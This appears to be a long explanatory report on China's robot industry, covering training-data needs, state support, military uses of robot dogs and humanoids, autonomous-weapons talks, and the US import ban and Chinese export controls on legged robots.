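The case for state support of robots depends mainly on the need for training data. CAICT cites an estimate that a robot model capable of a "ChatGPT moment" would need 12.7 million hours of data. About 21,200 robots could produce that in a year if each produced two useful hours a day on 300 days, and 10,000 robots would take a little over two years. Between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of good data exist worldwide today. The estimate uses a rule from language models that may not hold for robots, but it shows why officials want robots in workplaces quickly.

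Data from real work can be especially valuable because it includes the robot's own mistakes. In one project, AgiBot and a Shanghai research institute continually updated a model with data from robots on the job. Its average score for the steps of long tasks was nearly 50% higher than that of a model trained only on demonstrations.

The centres' recordings are less promising. If ten million hours a year were all good data, the centres would almost meet the 12.7-million-hour estimate within about 15 months. CAICT does not expect this, and its account of the problems is surprisingly blunt for a state institute:

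- Centres tend to choose tasks that are easy to record and to show visitors, such as folding towels and tidying desks. Few attempt harder ones, such as pulling a tangle of wet clothes out of a washing machine and hanging it up.
- A single task often involves only a few objects in a few arrangements.
- Each centre has its own rules for what counts as a success and whether to keep failures.
- Companies are reluctant to share data because their recording methods are part of their competitive advantage.

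Basic errors are common too. When Alibaba's researchers checked one open collection, 81% of the recordings from one type of robot arm failed a test of whether the commands matched the arm's movements. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) reports that much of the data from the early centres is incompatible with other platforms. Common rules could fix some of these problems, and the state is well placed to impose them.

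Private companies have also collected a lot of data, as Xiaomi did with its handheld grippers. The American company Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of real-world data, and CAICT reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones. The United States and South Korea have private training centres too, including one in Massachusetts with 100 robots.

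In China, too, companies started first. CAICT says that AgiBot and others began building large data centres on their own initiative in 2024. Shanghai gave AgiBot its site rent-free, but a company with AgiBot's ambitions would probably have paid rent if necessary.

Foreign robots have also improved without a programme like China's. Gasgoo describes a live stream in which three of Figure's humanoids sorted about 249,600 parcels in 200 hours, or 21 a minute, compared with 30 to 40 for a person. No result from China's June programme is as detailed yet. State support may still lead to better AI, but most of the progress so far has come from methods and data that companies developed for their own reasons.

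A proper test would compare similar companies that did and did not get support. Wuhan's sales targets might make this possible, because companies just above and just below a target should be very similar. Comparing the ten provinces in the June programme with the rest of China would be less useful, because the ministries chose places that already had strong robot industries.

### Are robots like electric cars and solar panels?

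China has used a similar approach before, in electric cars and solar panels. Governments subsidised many companies, encouraged them to build factories early and let them compete until prices collapsed. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, says this made profits almost impossible for years but left China with a handful of companies that could compete worldwide. "Waste is not an accident in this model," she told Reuters. She sees it as part of how the system discovers what works.

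About 150 companies trying different hands, bodies and training methods will find good ideas that five would miss. MERICS describes them as a varied group, with some working on movement, some on AI models and others on parts or software.

But cars and solar panels were already mature products when China expanded production, whereas a cheaper humanoid is useful only if it can do the work. Manufacturing experience also improves motors and gears much more directly than it improves a robot's ability to work out how to grip a bag.

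Humanoids also differ from electric cars in who buys them. Subsidies encouraged millions of people to buy electric cars, and drivers soon noticed if a car was bad. With humanoids, a government is often both investor and customer, and officials who have promoted a local robot company may be slow to admit that its robots are not being used.

The precedent is therefore a good reason to expect more robots at lower prices, but only weak evidence that AI will improve. Wu (2026), in *China's real robot revolution is not about humanoids*, also sees China's strength as expanding production and building supply chains.

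### Official warnings and the expected shake-out

In November 2025, the NDRC said that China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, more than its number of electric-car brands. It said they were crowding into the field before the technology and business models had matured. On 28 August 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao told robot companies to avoid "blind imitation" and a herd mentality, according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market* that Li's advice was for governments as well as companies.

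The first warning had little visible effect. Chinese companies had announced more than 330 humanoid models by the end of 2025 and more than 400 by June 2026. Local governments kept planning new training centres. The June notice tells provinces not to pick the same kinds of site, but the quota of 20 per province also gives each one a reason to build up its own robot companies.

The humanoid industry is still too small to threaten the wider economy. China's robot sector, which includes factory arms, had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan in 2025, about a hundred times the worldwide revenue from humanoids. A crash would mainly hurt investors, local governments and the companies' staff. In *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, Kynge (2026) links the fear that Beijing's ambitions exceed demand to Unitree's stock-market debut, and expects that fear to last until the robots have their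 "ChatGPT moment".

Many founders and investors expect companies to start merging or failing in late 2026 or 2027, as officials cut subsidies and focus on the strongest companies. Robert Wu, a Shanghai investor, says companies are raising as much money as they can now to survive. Analysts often name Unitree and UBTech as likely survivors. Unitree has cash and foreign customers, though it could lose some of those customers to trade restrictions. UBTech is more vulnerable because a cut in state orders would remove much of the demand for its robots just as it tries to sell 5,000 Walker robots in a year.

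## What do armed forces want from these robots?

Armed forces mainly want robots to scout, carry things and take risks in place of soldiers. China's army already trains with armed robot dogs, which state media call "robot wolves". Its researchers are also studying humanoids. But in September 2026, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that the news agency had reviewed more than 100 tenders, studies, patents and other records and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

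### What the Chinese records show

In May 2025, the PLA issued a tender for a humanoid robot, including installation and training. A notice four months later requested a system to help a humanoid perceive its surroundings and use its hands. The notice gave a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research university. In June 2026, the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label training data for humanoids, including data on the terrain they could cross.

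A tender is evidence of what a buyer wants, but Reuters couldn't find out whether any company had filled the 2025 tenders. An order for a single humanoid also fits a laboratory rather than a fighting unit. The $300,000 is roughly a thousandth of what Chinese governments spent on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026. Secret contracts could add a lot to this amount, but the published ones look like early research. They also suggest that the PLA faces the same bottlenecks as civilian companies in perception, hands and data.

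NUDT held a robot contest in June 2025. In one event, which simulated infiltration behind enemy lines, robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. Another event covered identity checks, discipline inspections and patrols at military bases. The university hoped the contest would help humanoids eventually "move toward the battlefield". The events suggest which tasks interest the university, but Baptista does not report any scores that would show whether robots can do them.

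Two months later, researchers at NUDT's test centre in Xi'an published a model of an assault on an occupied building. In the model, six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, worked alongside soldiers. The researchers assumed equipment they expected to exist in five to ten years. They didn't specify the robots' weapons, when the robots could open fire or what they should do about civilians.

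PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, is more enthusiastic. In July 2025 it carried an article arguing that humanoids could move from supporting combat to a primary role in it, and after the 2026 Robot Games it urged researchers to get the technology onto training grounds faster. Such articles show that the idea has supporters in the military, but they are not purchasing plans. Wang Yonghua of the Academy of Military Sciences was more cautious in a commentary that November, writing that humanoids would "stream onto the battlefield" only after breakthroughs in movement, perception and intelligence, along with much cheaper production.

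### Robot wolves

The evidence for quadrupeds is much stronger, because Chinese troops have trained with them in public for more than two years. At an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, the PLA used two robot dogs, weighing about 15 kg and 50 kg. The smaller one could operate for two to four hours, send live video and plan its own route, according to Chinese state television reports cited by Janes, a defence publisher. State television also showed a robot dog firing a rifle at a target.

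The robot wolves are a later, purpose-built design. Their developer started work on combat quadrupeds in 2020, according to Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat*. DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025) reported that they first appeared in a public exercise in July 2025, with two infantry companies of the 76th Group Army. The following month, state television said they could approach an enemy stealthily and shoot precisely, according to The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025).

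In October 2025, the robot wolves took part in a practice beach landing by troops who would probably be involved in any attack on Taiwan. People steered the armed robots by remote control, although one robot appeared to scout autonomously using lidar, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. Army Recognition's *Chinese Military Tests Armed Robot Dogs and FPV Drones in Amphibious Drill* (2025) describes gaps in control, survivability and logistics. iHLS's *AI-Driven “Wolf Robots” Enhance Frontline Operational Capabilities* gives a second-hand account of a drill in which unarmoured robots were hard to hide in open terrain and light gunfire destroyed one.

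State television showed robot wolves in simulated street fighting in March 2026. TVB News' *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026) reported more than 100 of them, carrying 25 kg. If each carried that much, 100 would move 2.5 tonnes, about as much as one small truck. Robots like these are therefore useful for carrying supplies only where a truck can't go or would be too easy to hit. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) reported that robot dogs appeared again in an army exercise in August 2026, this time with small drones.

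Exercises in several regions, a parade in September 2025 and film of about 100 robots make it likely that the PLA owns at least that many. They are much weaker evidence of how well the robots would fight, because the army chooses the ground for an exercise, knows roughly what the other side will do and decides which footage to release. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, from an Indian university, overstates the evidence when it treats the October landing as confirmation that robot dogs are now a standard part of Chinese combat units. Confirming that would take figures for how many units have the robots and how often the machines break down, and the PLA does not appear to have published either.

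Some military films are not evidence of what robots can do. In December 2025, the PLA command responsible for Taiwan released an entirely AI-generated montage of humanoids and quadrupeds overwhelming the island's defences.

### Norinco's humanoid

In early December 2026, state television showed a military humanoid made by Norinco, a state-owned arms company. The adult-sized robot had camouflage colouring, a helmet and body armour. It crawled under barbed wire, put down a mock explosive charge, and worked with three robot wolves at a weapons test site. Chinese government media reported prototypes for engineering work, chemical defence and scouting, and said the "humanoid robot soldier" is due to make its public debut at the Zhuhai airshow, which opens on 7 December.

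The broadcaster didn't say whether the robot could act autonomously or how many Norinco had built, according to *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*. Chinese government media said the robot copied an operator's movements, so a person probably controlled at least part of the performance. The film is good evidence that a prototype exists and can crawl, but not of how reliably it crawls.

The robot may be a version of Fuxi, a humanoid weighing about 90 kg that Norinco announced in August for sentry duty, reconnaissance and dangerous work. Fuxi can reproduce an operator's movements in real time, according to People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot, enabling remote human control* (2026). Remote control avoids relying on AI, the weakest part of today's humanoids, as the G1's results in the independent tests showed. But each robot then needs its own operator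 and a fast, reliable connection.

Norinco also says that all of Fuxi's technology is Chinese. If so, the company has avoided most civilian makers' dependence on Nvidia, and that independence would matter more to an army than to a university.

AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, is developing a humanoid called Fengxing-001 that could load missiles onto planes. Its staff said that two or three of the robots could load a missile, which normally takes four to six people, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026). Each robot can handle 15 kg, so three could lift 45 kg. The American Sidewinder, a fairly light air-to-air missile, weighs about 85 kg, so the robots would need a hoist or a trolley to take the rest of the weight. Fengxing-001 also jogs at 3 km/h, slower than most people walk.

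AVIC has also tested the robot as a pilot, so far only in simulation. Its staff said a version without the lower body would cost a tenth as much as converting an old aircraft to fly unmanned. This is one of the better arguments for a human shape, because existing cockpits were designed for human hands.

### How civilian and military work connect

Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian companies, universities and the armed forces share technology. This suits robots well, because a robot dog needs the same kinds of motors, battery, lidar and control policy whether it carries a gas detector or a rifle. The smaller dog in Cambodia had about the same weight and battery life as Unitree's Go2, which anyone can buy. This suggests that the army was using something close to a consumer product, though it doesn't prove that the dog was a Go2. FDD (2026) likewise attributes the robot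 wolves partly to advances in commercial robotics and lidar.

Robot makers and defence researchers also have a formal link. In November 2025, China's industry ministry set up a 65-member committee to write standards for humanoids. Its vice chairs include the founders of Unitree and AgiBot. *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) identifies one member from a military electronics institute and four from universities that do defence research. Huawei, SenseTime, ZTE and China Mobile also have seats. The US government has sanctioned or listed all four companies over security or human rights concerns.

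Cheung infers from the committee's membership, not from any standard it has written, that it will make humanoids "dual-use by design", meaning suitable for both civilian and military work. The membership makes some military influence likely, but the five defence-linked members Cheung names hold about 8% of the seats. Some of the five come from universities that are among China's best in robotics, so a purely civilian committee might have invited them too. The features Cheung expects the military to want, such as secure communications and resistance to electromagnetic interference, would also be useful in a power station.

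In October 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and three other organisations promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to check, where possible, how customers planned to use the robots. The promise gives them little control over a robot that someone buys through a dealer and then fits with a gun, and it doesn't rule out unarmed military uses such as scouting.

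Unitree based the design of its best-selling robot dogs on research that the US military funded, according to an August 2026 Reuters report mentioned by Baptista.

### Armed robot dogs in Haiti and elsewhere

On 12 November 2026, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador released a video of robot dogs with guns on their backs accompanying Salvadoran soldiers in Haiti. Bukele had sent about 2,500 troops there after four Salvadoran technicians disappeared in an ambush. In September, El Salvador had presented its robot dogs as drug detectors. That first video from Haiti didn't show them firing, and officials didn't disclose how soldiers controlled them, according to Matthews (2026), in *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive*.

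Federalna's *Robotski pas učestvovao u operaciji salvadorskih snaga na Haitiju* (2026) reported that Bukele posted more footage on 29 November. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* describes a November video, probably this one, in which a robot dog beside a soldier fires into a dark doorway. If the footage is genuine, a robot dog has fired a weapon during a real operation, though not necessarily at anyone. The Salvadoran government filmed and selected the scenes, and a robot firing once for the camera may have contributed nothing to the raid.

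Nobody has confirmed who made these robots, and Matthews reports that El Salvador has not disclosed the manufacturer. Alvy (2026), in *Perros robóticos con fusiles*, a post on a Spanish technology blog, names Unitree and adds that the company had begged people not to arm its robots. Unitree is a reasonable guess because it sells more robot dogs than anyone else, but that is weak evidence about any particular machine. Even if Unitree made them, that wouldn't show it knew about the guns.

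Two American companies, Ghost Robotics and SWORD International, presented a quadruped with a remotely operated rifle in 2021, before China showed an armed robot dog in public. US Marine special forces were reportedly testing armed robot dogs by 2024. The US Army has since launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, which is more than the PLA's published data budget but tiny by military standards.

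Other armies use robot dogs mostly to keep watch and carry loads. India deployed about 100 in high border areas in 2024 for surveillance and logistics, according to *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*. In June 2026, Taiwan's military unveiled robot dogs that would patrol remote outposts in the South China Sea and reduce the number of people needed there, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan’s robodogs signal military shift to unmanned systems in rivalry with China* (2026).

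### Which jobs can the robots do?

Military usefulness depends on the task, as it does in factories.

| Task | Robot dogs | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Useful now, especially in buildings and tunnels | Possible, but more expensive and less stable |
| Guarding a base | Useful now, much like civilian patrols | Possible with an operator |
| Carrying supplies | About 25 kg each | About 20 kg, by AVIC's figures |
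| Bomb disposal | Possible with an arm and an operator | Possible with an operator, but unproven |
| Combat | Armed versions exist, but their value is unproven | Not practical yet |

Robot dogs suit scouting for the same reasons they suit inspection, but the ground is often rougher. If a robot got stuck as often as the Go2 did in the English woodland, soldiers would have to keep rescuing it or leave it behind.

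Bomb disposal requires handling objects, but an operator can make the decisions and the work can take an hour. Tracked robots with arms have done it since the 1970s. A robot dog with an arm can also climb steep stairs and step over rubble. A humanoid's second hand would help with opening a bag or a car door, but a fall near a bomb would be dangerous.

Humanoids would face several problems in combat. Unitree's standard H2 runs for about three hours, while soldiers may be out for days. A two-legged robot will probably fall if a bullet breaks one knee. If jamming cuts its radio link, a teleoperated robot can keep its balance but receives no instructions. An autonomous robot would need far better AI than any in the tests described earlier. It would also have to reload, clear jammed weapons and open unfamiliar doors. Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters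 that battlefields challenge robots in unpredictable ways.

Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doesn't consider humanoids practical on the battlefield today but thinks they could be in five to ten years. The NUDT paper makes the same assumption. That timeline is plausible for teleoperated robots in limited roles. For robots that fight on their own, it depends on the same progress in AI that civilian companies are waiting for, and mistakes would be much more serious.

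#### Compared with drones

Any ground robot also has to compete with cheap drones. The small attack drones both sides use in Ukraine often cost about $500 each. Unitree's robot dogs sold for an average of roughly $4,500 between 2023 and 2025, and UBTech's full-size humanoids sell for about $95,000 each. Armoured military versions would cost more. Drones can also fly over the mud, walls and barbed wire that legged robots have to cross.

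Ground robots are better suited to heavy loads and long jobs than small drones, most of which can fly for less than an hour. In Ukraine, drones have transformed scouting and attack, while ground robots carry supplies and retrieve casualties. Most of those ground robots have wheels or tracks, which are cheaper than legs and can carry more.

That leaves stairs, rubble, tunnels and the insides of ships for legged robots. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, thinks humanoids could become useful in some of these places because they can climb and handle objects. For simple scouting and supply, she expects four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots to remain cheaper and easier to use in large numbers.

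### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons. An expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Most governments wanted more. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the conference is part of a weapons convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the final text uses "elaborate" instead, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United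 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty and regards the result as a failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Rules on autonomous weapons might not cover most of the robots in this section. UN guidance defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A teleoperated humanoid doesn't meet that definition. Neither do the robot wolves if, as their developer says, they lock on to a target by themselves but wait for a person's permission to fire. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control.

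However, a robot that can already find and track a target may need only a software change to fire without human approval. An inspector couldn't easily tell from the machine's appearance which version of the software it was running. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if one person has to answer requests from many robots within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules, has warned that autonomous weapons may fail to recognise when someone is surrendering, because that depends on context and intent.

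## Why are the United States and China restricting trade in robots?

Both governments say they are protecting national security. The United States is keeping new foreign-made robots out of its market, and China will soon require licences to export its heavier and more capable robot dogs. Both measures also serve commercial interests, and the American one looks designed at least as much to bring manufacturing home as to stop spying.

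### What the United States has restricted

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecoms equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The list covers equipment that the US government considers an unacceptable security risk, and its first entries were products from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

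A group of security agencies convened by the White House, not the FCC, assessed the risk. The group sent the FCC a formal finding the day before, and the law then required the FCC to update the list, according to the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

The definition of a robot is broad. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a device has to meet all of these conditions:

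- It moves on the ground.
- It can operate at a distance from a person.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls it.

Nearly all humanoids and robot dogs meet these conditions, and so do many robot vacuums and lawn mowers. The definition leaves out cars, drones, trains, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Some of these products have their own rules.

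The listing doesn't mention China. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its parts cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If a humanoid's parts cost $50,000, less than $17,500 of that can be spent on foreign parts now, and less than $12,500 from 2029. Japanese gears and German screws count as foreign too, so a robot assembled by an American company in Texas could still be on the list.

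Lawyers disagree about how strict this test is. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says that the rule on parts does not apply to products that are "commercially available off-the-shelf", but K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) cites FCC guidance under which a robot qualifies only if it passes the 65% test. If Morrison Foerster is right, a company could sell robots built in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts.

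### What stays legal

The ban applies only to new models. People can keep the robots they have, and shops can keep importing and selling any model the FCC authorised before 28 July. The ban does not stop federal agencies from buying foreign robots, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). A defence bill the House of Representatives passed six days earlier would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by China and other "foreign adversaries", but Cleary Trade Watch (2026) expects the bill to have little practical effect because of existing restrictions.

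Makers can't change the hardware of older robots, but until at least 1 January 2029 they can send them software updates that protect consumers. Unitree can therefore keep selling a robot that already has authorisation, but the H2-X, which it presented in October, probably needs an exemption.

Only the Department of War, as the US government now calls its defence department, can grant that exemption, known as a conditional approval. Applicants have until 1 January 2028. They must disclose their owners and suppliers and submit a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring, new factory space and investment. Morrison Foerster considers an application "highly unlikely" to succeed if the supply chain relies significantly on China.

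Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC has since granted its first waiver for robots. It probably went to the American chipmaker Intel, which received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Letting Intel equip its factories fits the aim of building up American industry, and it doesn't suggest that Unitree would also get a waiver.

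### How strong is the security argument?

The agencies gave two reasons for the ban. Foreign governments or criminals could use networked robots to spy on Americans or could take control of the machines, and dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national defence.

K&L Gates lists three incidents that the agencies used as evidence:

- In early 2026, a security flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including their live camera pictures, sound and maps of people's homes.
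- In September 2025, researchers published a flaw, reportedly in Unitree robots, that let an attacker take over one robot and look for others nearby.
- In April 2025, a report identified a possible built-in "backdoor" in foreign-made robot dogs, which gave remote access to the camera and full control of the robot.

Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. It attributed the robot-dog problem to an outside company's remote-access service on an old model, the Go1, and said it had shut the service down.

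The incidents are good evidence that some robots had poor security, but not that the Chinese government has used a robot to spy. A security flaw left by carelessness is dangerous wherever the robot was made, because anyone who finds it can use it.

Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, which is a better reason to worry about Chinese makers in particular. A company might have to hand over recordings or send its robots a harmful update, whatever it had promised its customers. Testing a robot before sale can't rule out a harmful update later.

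But the FCC's definition fits this danger poorly. Sidley points out that it ignores where a robot and its software were designed, so a robot built in Ohio from American parts could run Chinese software and stay off the list. The list would also include a Japanese robot with excellent security. The models with the known flaws can stay on sale if they are already authorised.

One objection to the security case is that phones and cars collect much of the same data. The objection is stronger for phones, because the United States already has a separate rule against connected cars with Chinese or Russian links, while Americans carry millions of Chinese-made phones with cameras, microphones and location tracking. But a hijacked robot can do more damage than a phone because it can move through a building and physically injure people.

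Makers also need remote access to diagnose faults and repair software, and the FCC lets them keep updating older robots for this reason. The risk depends on who has access and whether the owner can see it and switch it off. Inspectors could check both, which would address spying more directly than adding up the cost of the parts.

The argument about dependence is stronger. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for some rare-earth magnets, and Elon Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's Optimus. A country whose warehouses and power stations relied on Chinese robots could have similar trouble getting spare parts. This risk is a reason to develop other suppliers, but it hardly justifies treating Japan and South Korea the same way as China.

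### The economic motive

China's commerce ministry called the ban unilateral protectionism that misuses national security, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots*. IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reported that some people in American manufacturing also see it as "market protectionism".

The application form supports them, because it covers a company's hiring plans and the size of its factory, which have no bearing on whether hackers can get into its robots. Sidley describes the approvals as industrial policy and notes that the agencies' finding opens with the Trump administration's plan for leading the world in AI. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, an American trade group, welcomed the decision and called the threat "real and documented", according to UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over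 Hacking Fears*. Some of its members would gain from less foreign competition.

Officials can sincerely believe that Chinese robots are dangerous and also want American factories to make the replacements. But if security were the only aim, it would make more sense to target Chinese companies and software and exempt robots that pass a security test.

### China's export licences

China retaliated within days, but its first measures did not target robots. On 5 August 2026, it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to a Chinese government bulletin from Shenzhen. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, describes the commerce ministry's measures as a response to the FCC's actions against China.

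China announced its controls on robot exports to all countries on 30 November, and they take effect on 29 December. Exporters will need a licence from the commerce ministry for any legged robot that reaches at least one of the thresholds in this table, taken from the government's notice.

| | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
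| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Works reliably at | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Radio set or satellite link |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Length of jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Height of climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

The weight limits apply at the robot's rated load, so they may include the weight of its cargo. "Radio set" presumably excludes Wi-Fi, because otherwise the rule would cover almost every robot dog.

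The rule also covers some complete joint units. A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specially for a controlled robot and it produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight. A 2 kg joint that produces 250 newton-metres exceeds both torque limits (250 / 2 = 125). A 3 kg joint with the same torque exceeds only the first (250 / 3 = 83), so it doesn't need a licence.

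Controls on software and know-how are much wider and apply to legged robots of every kind. Exporters will need licences for operating systems, simulators, and systems for collecting data and training AI models, if they were designed specially for legged robots. The same goes for the technology behind robot arms, dexterous hands, flexible joints, sensors, navigation and groups of robots that work together. The list does not include the hands themselves or motion-control technology for basic research.

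#### Why small robots escape

Two-legged robots are exempt from the hardware rule, unless they can join together to form a controlled machine. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) explains that small humanoids such as Unitree's R1 are well under the weight limit, but under the notice even a 100 kg humanoid wouldn't need a licence. Humanoids on an ordinary wheeled base also appear to be exempt, because they don't walk on legs.

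A small robot dog needs a licence if it reaches any of the thresholds. Unitree's Go2 weighs about 15 kg and is slower than 20 km/h, but the heavier B2 needs a licence because it can run at more than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h). Tian Feng, an analyst quoted by Chinese government media, expects the rules to have no effect on light consumer robots.

He is probably right, but the Go2's jumping could be a problem. In the research described earlier, a Go2 crossed a 70 cm gap, over the 60 cm limit. How far a robot dog jumps depends on its control policy as well as its motors, and the notice doesn't specify how to measure it. The Go2 should be within the limit if officials go by the maker's specifications, but it may not be if they go by the longest jump achieved with anyone's software.

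Exporters whose robots come close to a threshold must list the specifications on the customs form, and customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the figures. Even makers of robots not subject to export controls may therefore face delays.

#### Why China is doing this

The commerce ministry says it is controlling exports because the robots can do military reconnaissance and bomb disposal. It promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The hardware thresholds fit this explanation well, since an army would want a robot dog that can carry a load through extreme heat or cold and communicate by satellite.

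The controls on software and know-how fit it less well. A system for training a robot hand is equally useful for packing noodles and defusing bombs, and China is trying to lead in both. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that the measures could also signal that China intends to use its near-monopoly in many robot supply chains as leverage. Licences suit that purpose because officials can approve them quickly for one country and slowly for another. Nobody will know whether China uses them this way until it has handled some applications.

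### What the two rules mean together

The table assumes a new Chinese model with no American exemption.

| Robot | Can it enter the United States? | Does it need a Chinese licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged humanoid | No | No |
| Two-armed robot on a wheeled base | No | No |
| Small robot dog | No | Probably not |
| Heavy industrial robot dog | No | Yes |
| Fixed factory arm | Yes | Not under this rule |

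A humanoid also contains an operating system and a control policy. The notice doesn't make clear whether a maker needs a software licence to ship them inside an exempt robot. If one is needed, the exemption for two-legged robots would help makers much less.

#### American laboratories

Most humanoids sold in the United States are imported, particularly from China, according to RTHK's *China hits back at US import ban on humanoid robots* (2026). American developers rely heavily on Chinese robots for their AI research, and Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) describes the US import ban as a threat to a crucial link in the global supply chain. The Berkeley and Stanford team that taught a robot to do cartwheels used a Unitree G1, and Nvidia announced a research partnership with Unitree shortly before the ban.

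Laboratories will probably notice little at first, because they can still buy authorised models. The restrictions will become more of a problem as those models age. A laboratory buying a Chinese humanoid in 2028 may have to choose a design from early 2026, in a field where the winning half-marathon time fell by more than two-thirds in a year. Existing models could also disappear from the American market if a supplier stops making a part, because the maker can't change the hardware to use a substitute.

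Researchers can import some unauthorised devices for development, but K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the limit for foreign robots from 4,000 to 40. If the limit applies to each importer, 40 robots would be plenty for a university department but too few for a company that wants to collect training data with 100.

American robots will probably fill part of the gap, but a laboratory that can afford only one of them instead of several G1s will run fewer experiments. How many fewer depends on what the next American models cost.

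#### Companies that buy Chinese joints

Modern Robotics & A.I. predicts that China's controls on components and software could matter far more to foreign makers than its controls on robots. This looks doubtful for joints, because the rule covers only those specially designed for controlled robots. Two-legged robots aren't controlled, so suppliers shouldn't need a licence to sell foreign makers joints for humanoids, though they probably would for heavy robot dogs.

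For American humanoid makers, their own government's rule is the bigger obstacle. They can import Chinese joints freely, because the FCC did not list parts separately, but the joints count toward the 35% of parts cost that can be foreign. If Chinese joints make up 40% of that cost, the robot is legally foreign even if every other part is American.

Chinese companies that want to build robots in the United States could need permission from both governments. The US government would want to see a plan for an American factory, and the Chinese government might require a licence before the companies could transfer their designs for robot arms and hands.

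#### Chinese sales

Losing the American market would hurt some Chinese companies much more than others. Chinese government media gave these shares of revenue from abroad:

| Company | Share of revenue from abroad |
|---|---|
| Unitree | 44% in 2025 |
| UBTech | 24% in 2025, including Hong Kong |
| Deep Robotics | 18% in 2025 |
| AgiBot | Under 10% in 2025, nearly 20% in the first half of 2026 |

The industry alliance's estimates cited earlier imply that about 9% of Chinese humanoids went to North America in 2025. The industry's shipments are growing by several times that percentage, so losing the American market would be a setback rather than a disaster. Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers* reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, also expects the ban to have a "minimal" overall effect, though he thinks it will disrupt American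 sales in the short term.

Unitree has the most to lose from the American ban, but Deep Robotics may have more to lose from China's licences because it sells mainly industrial robot dogs. Stan (2026) reported in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2% after China announced the licences. The drop was modest compared with the share's earlier swings.

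#### Other countries

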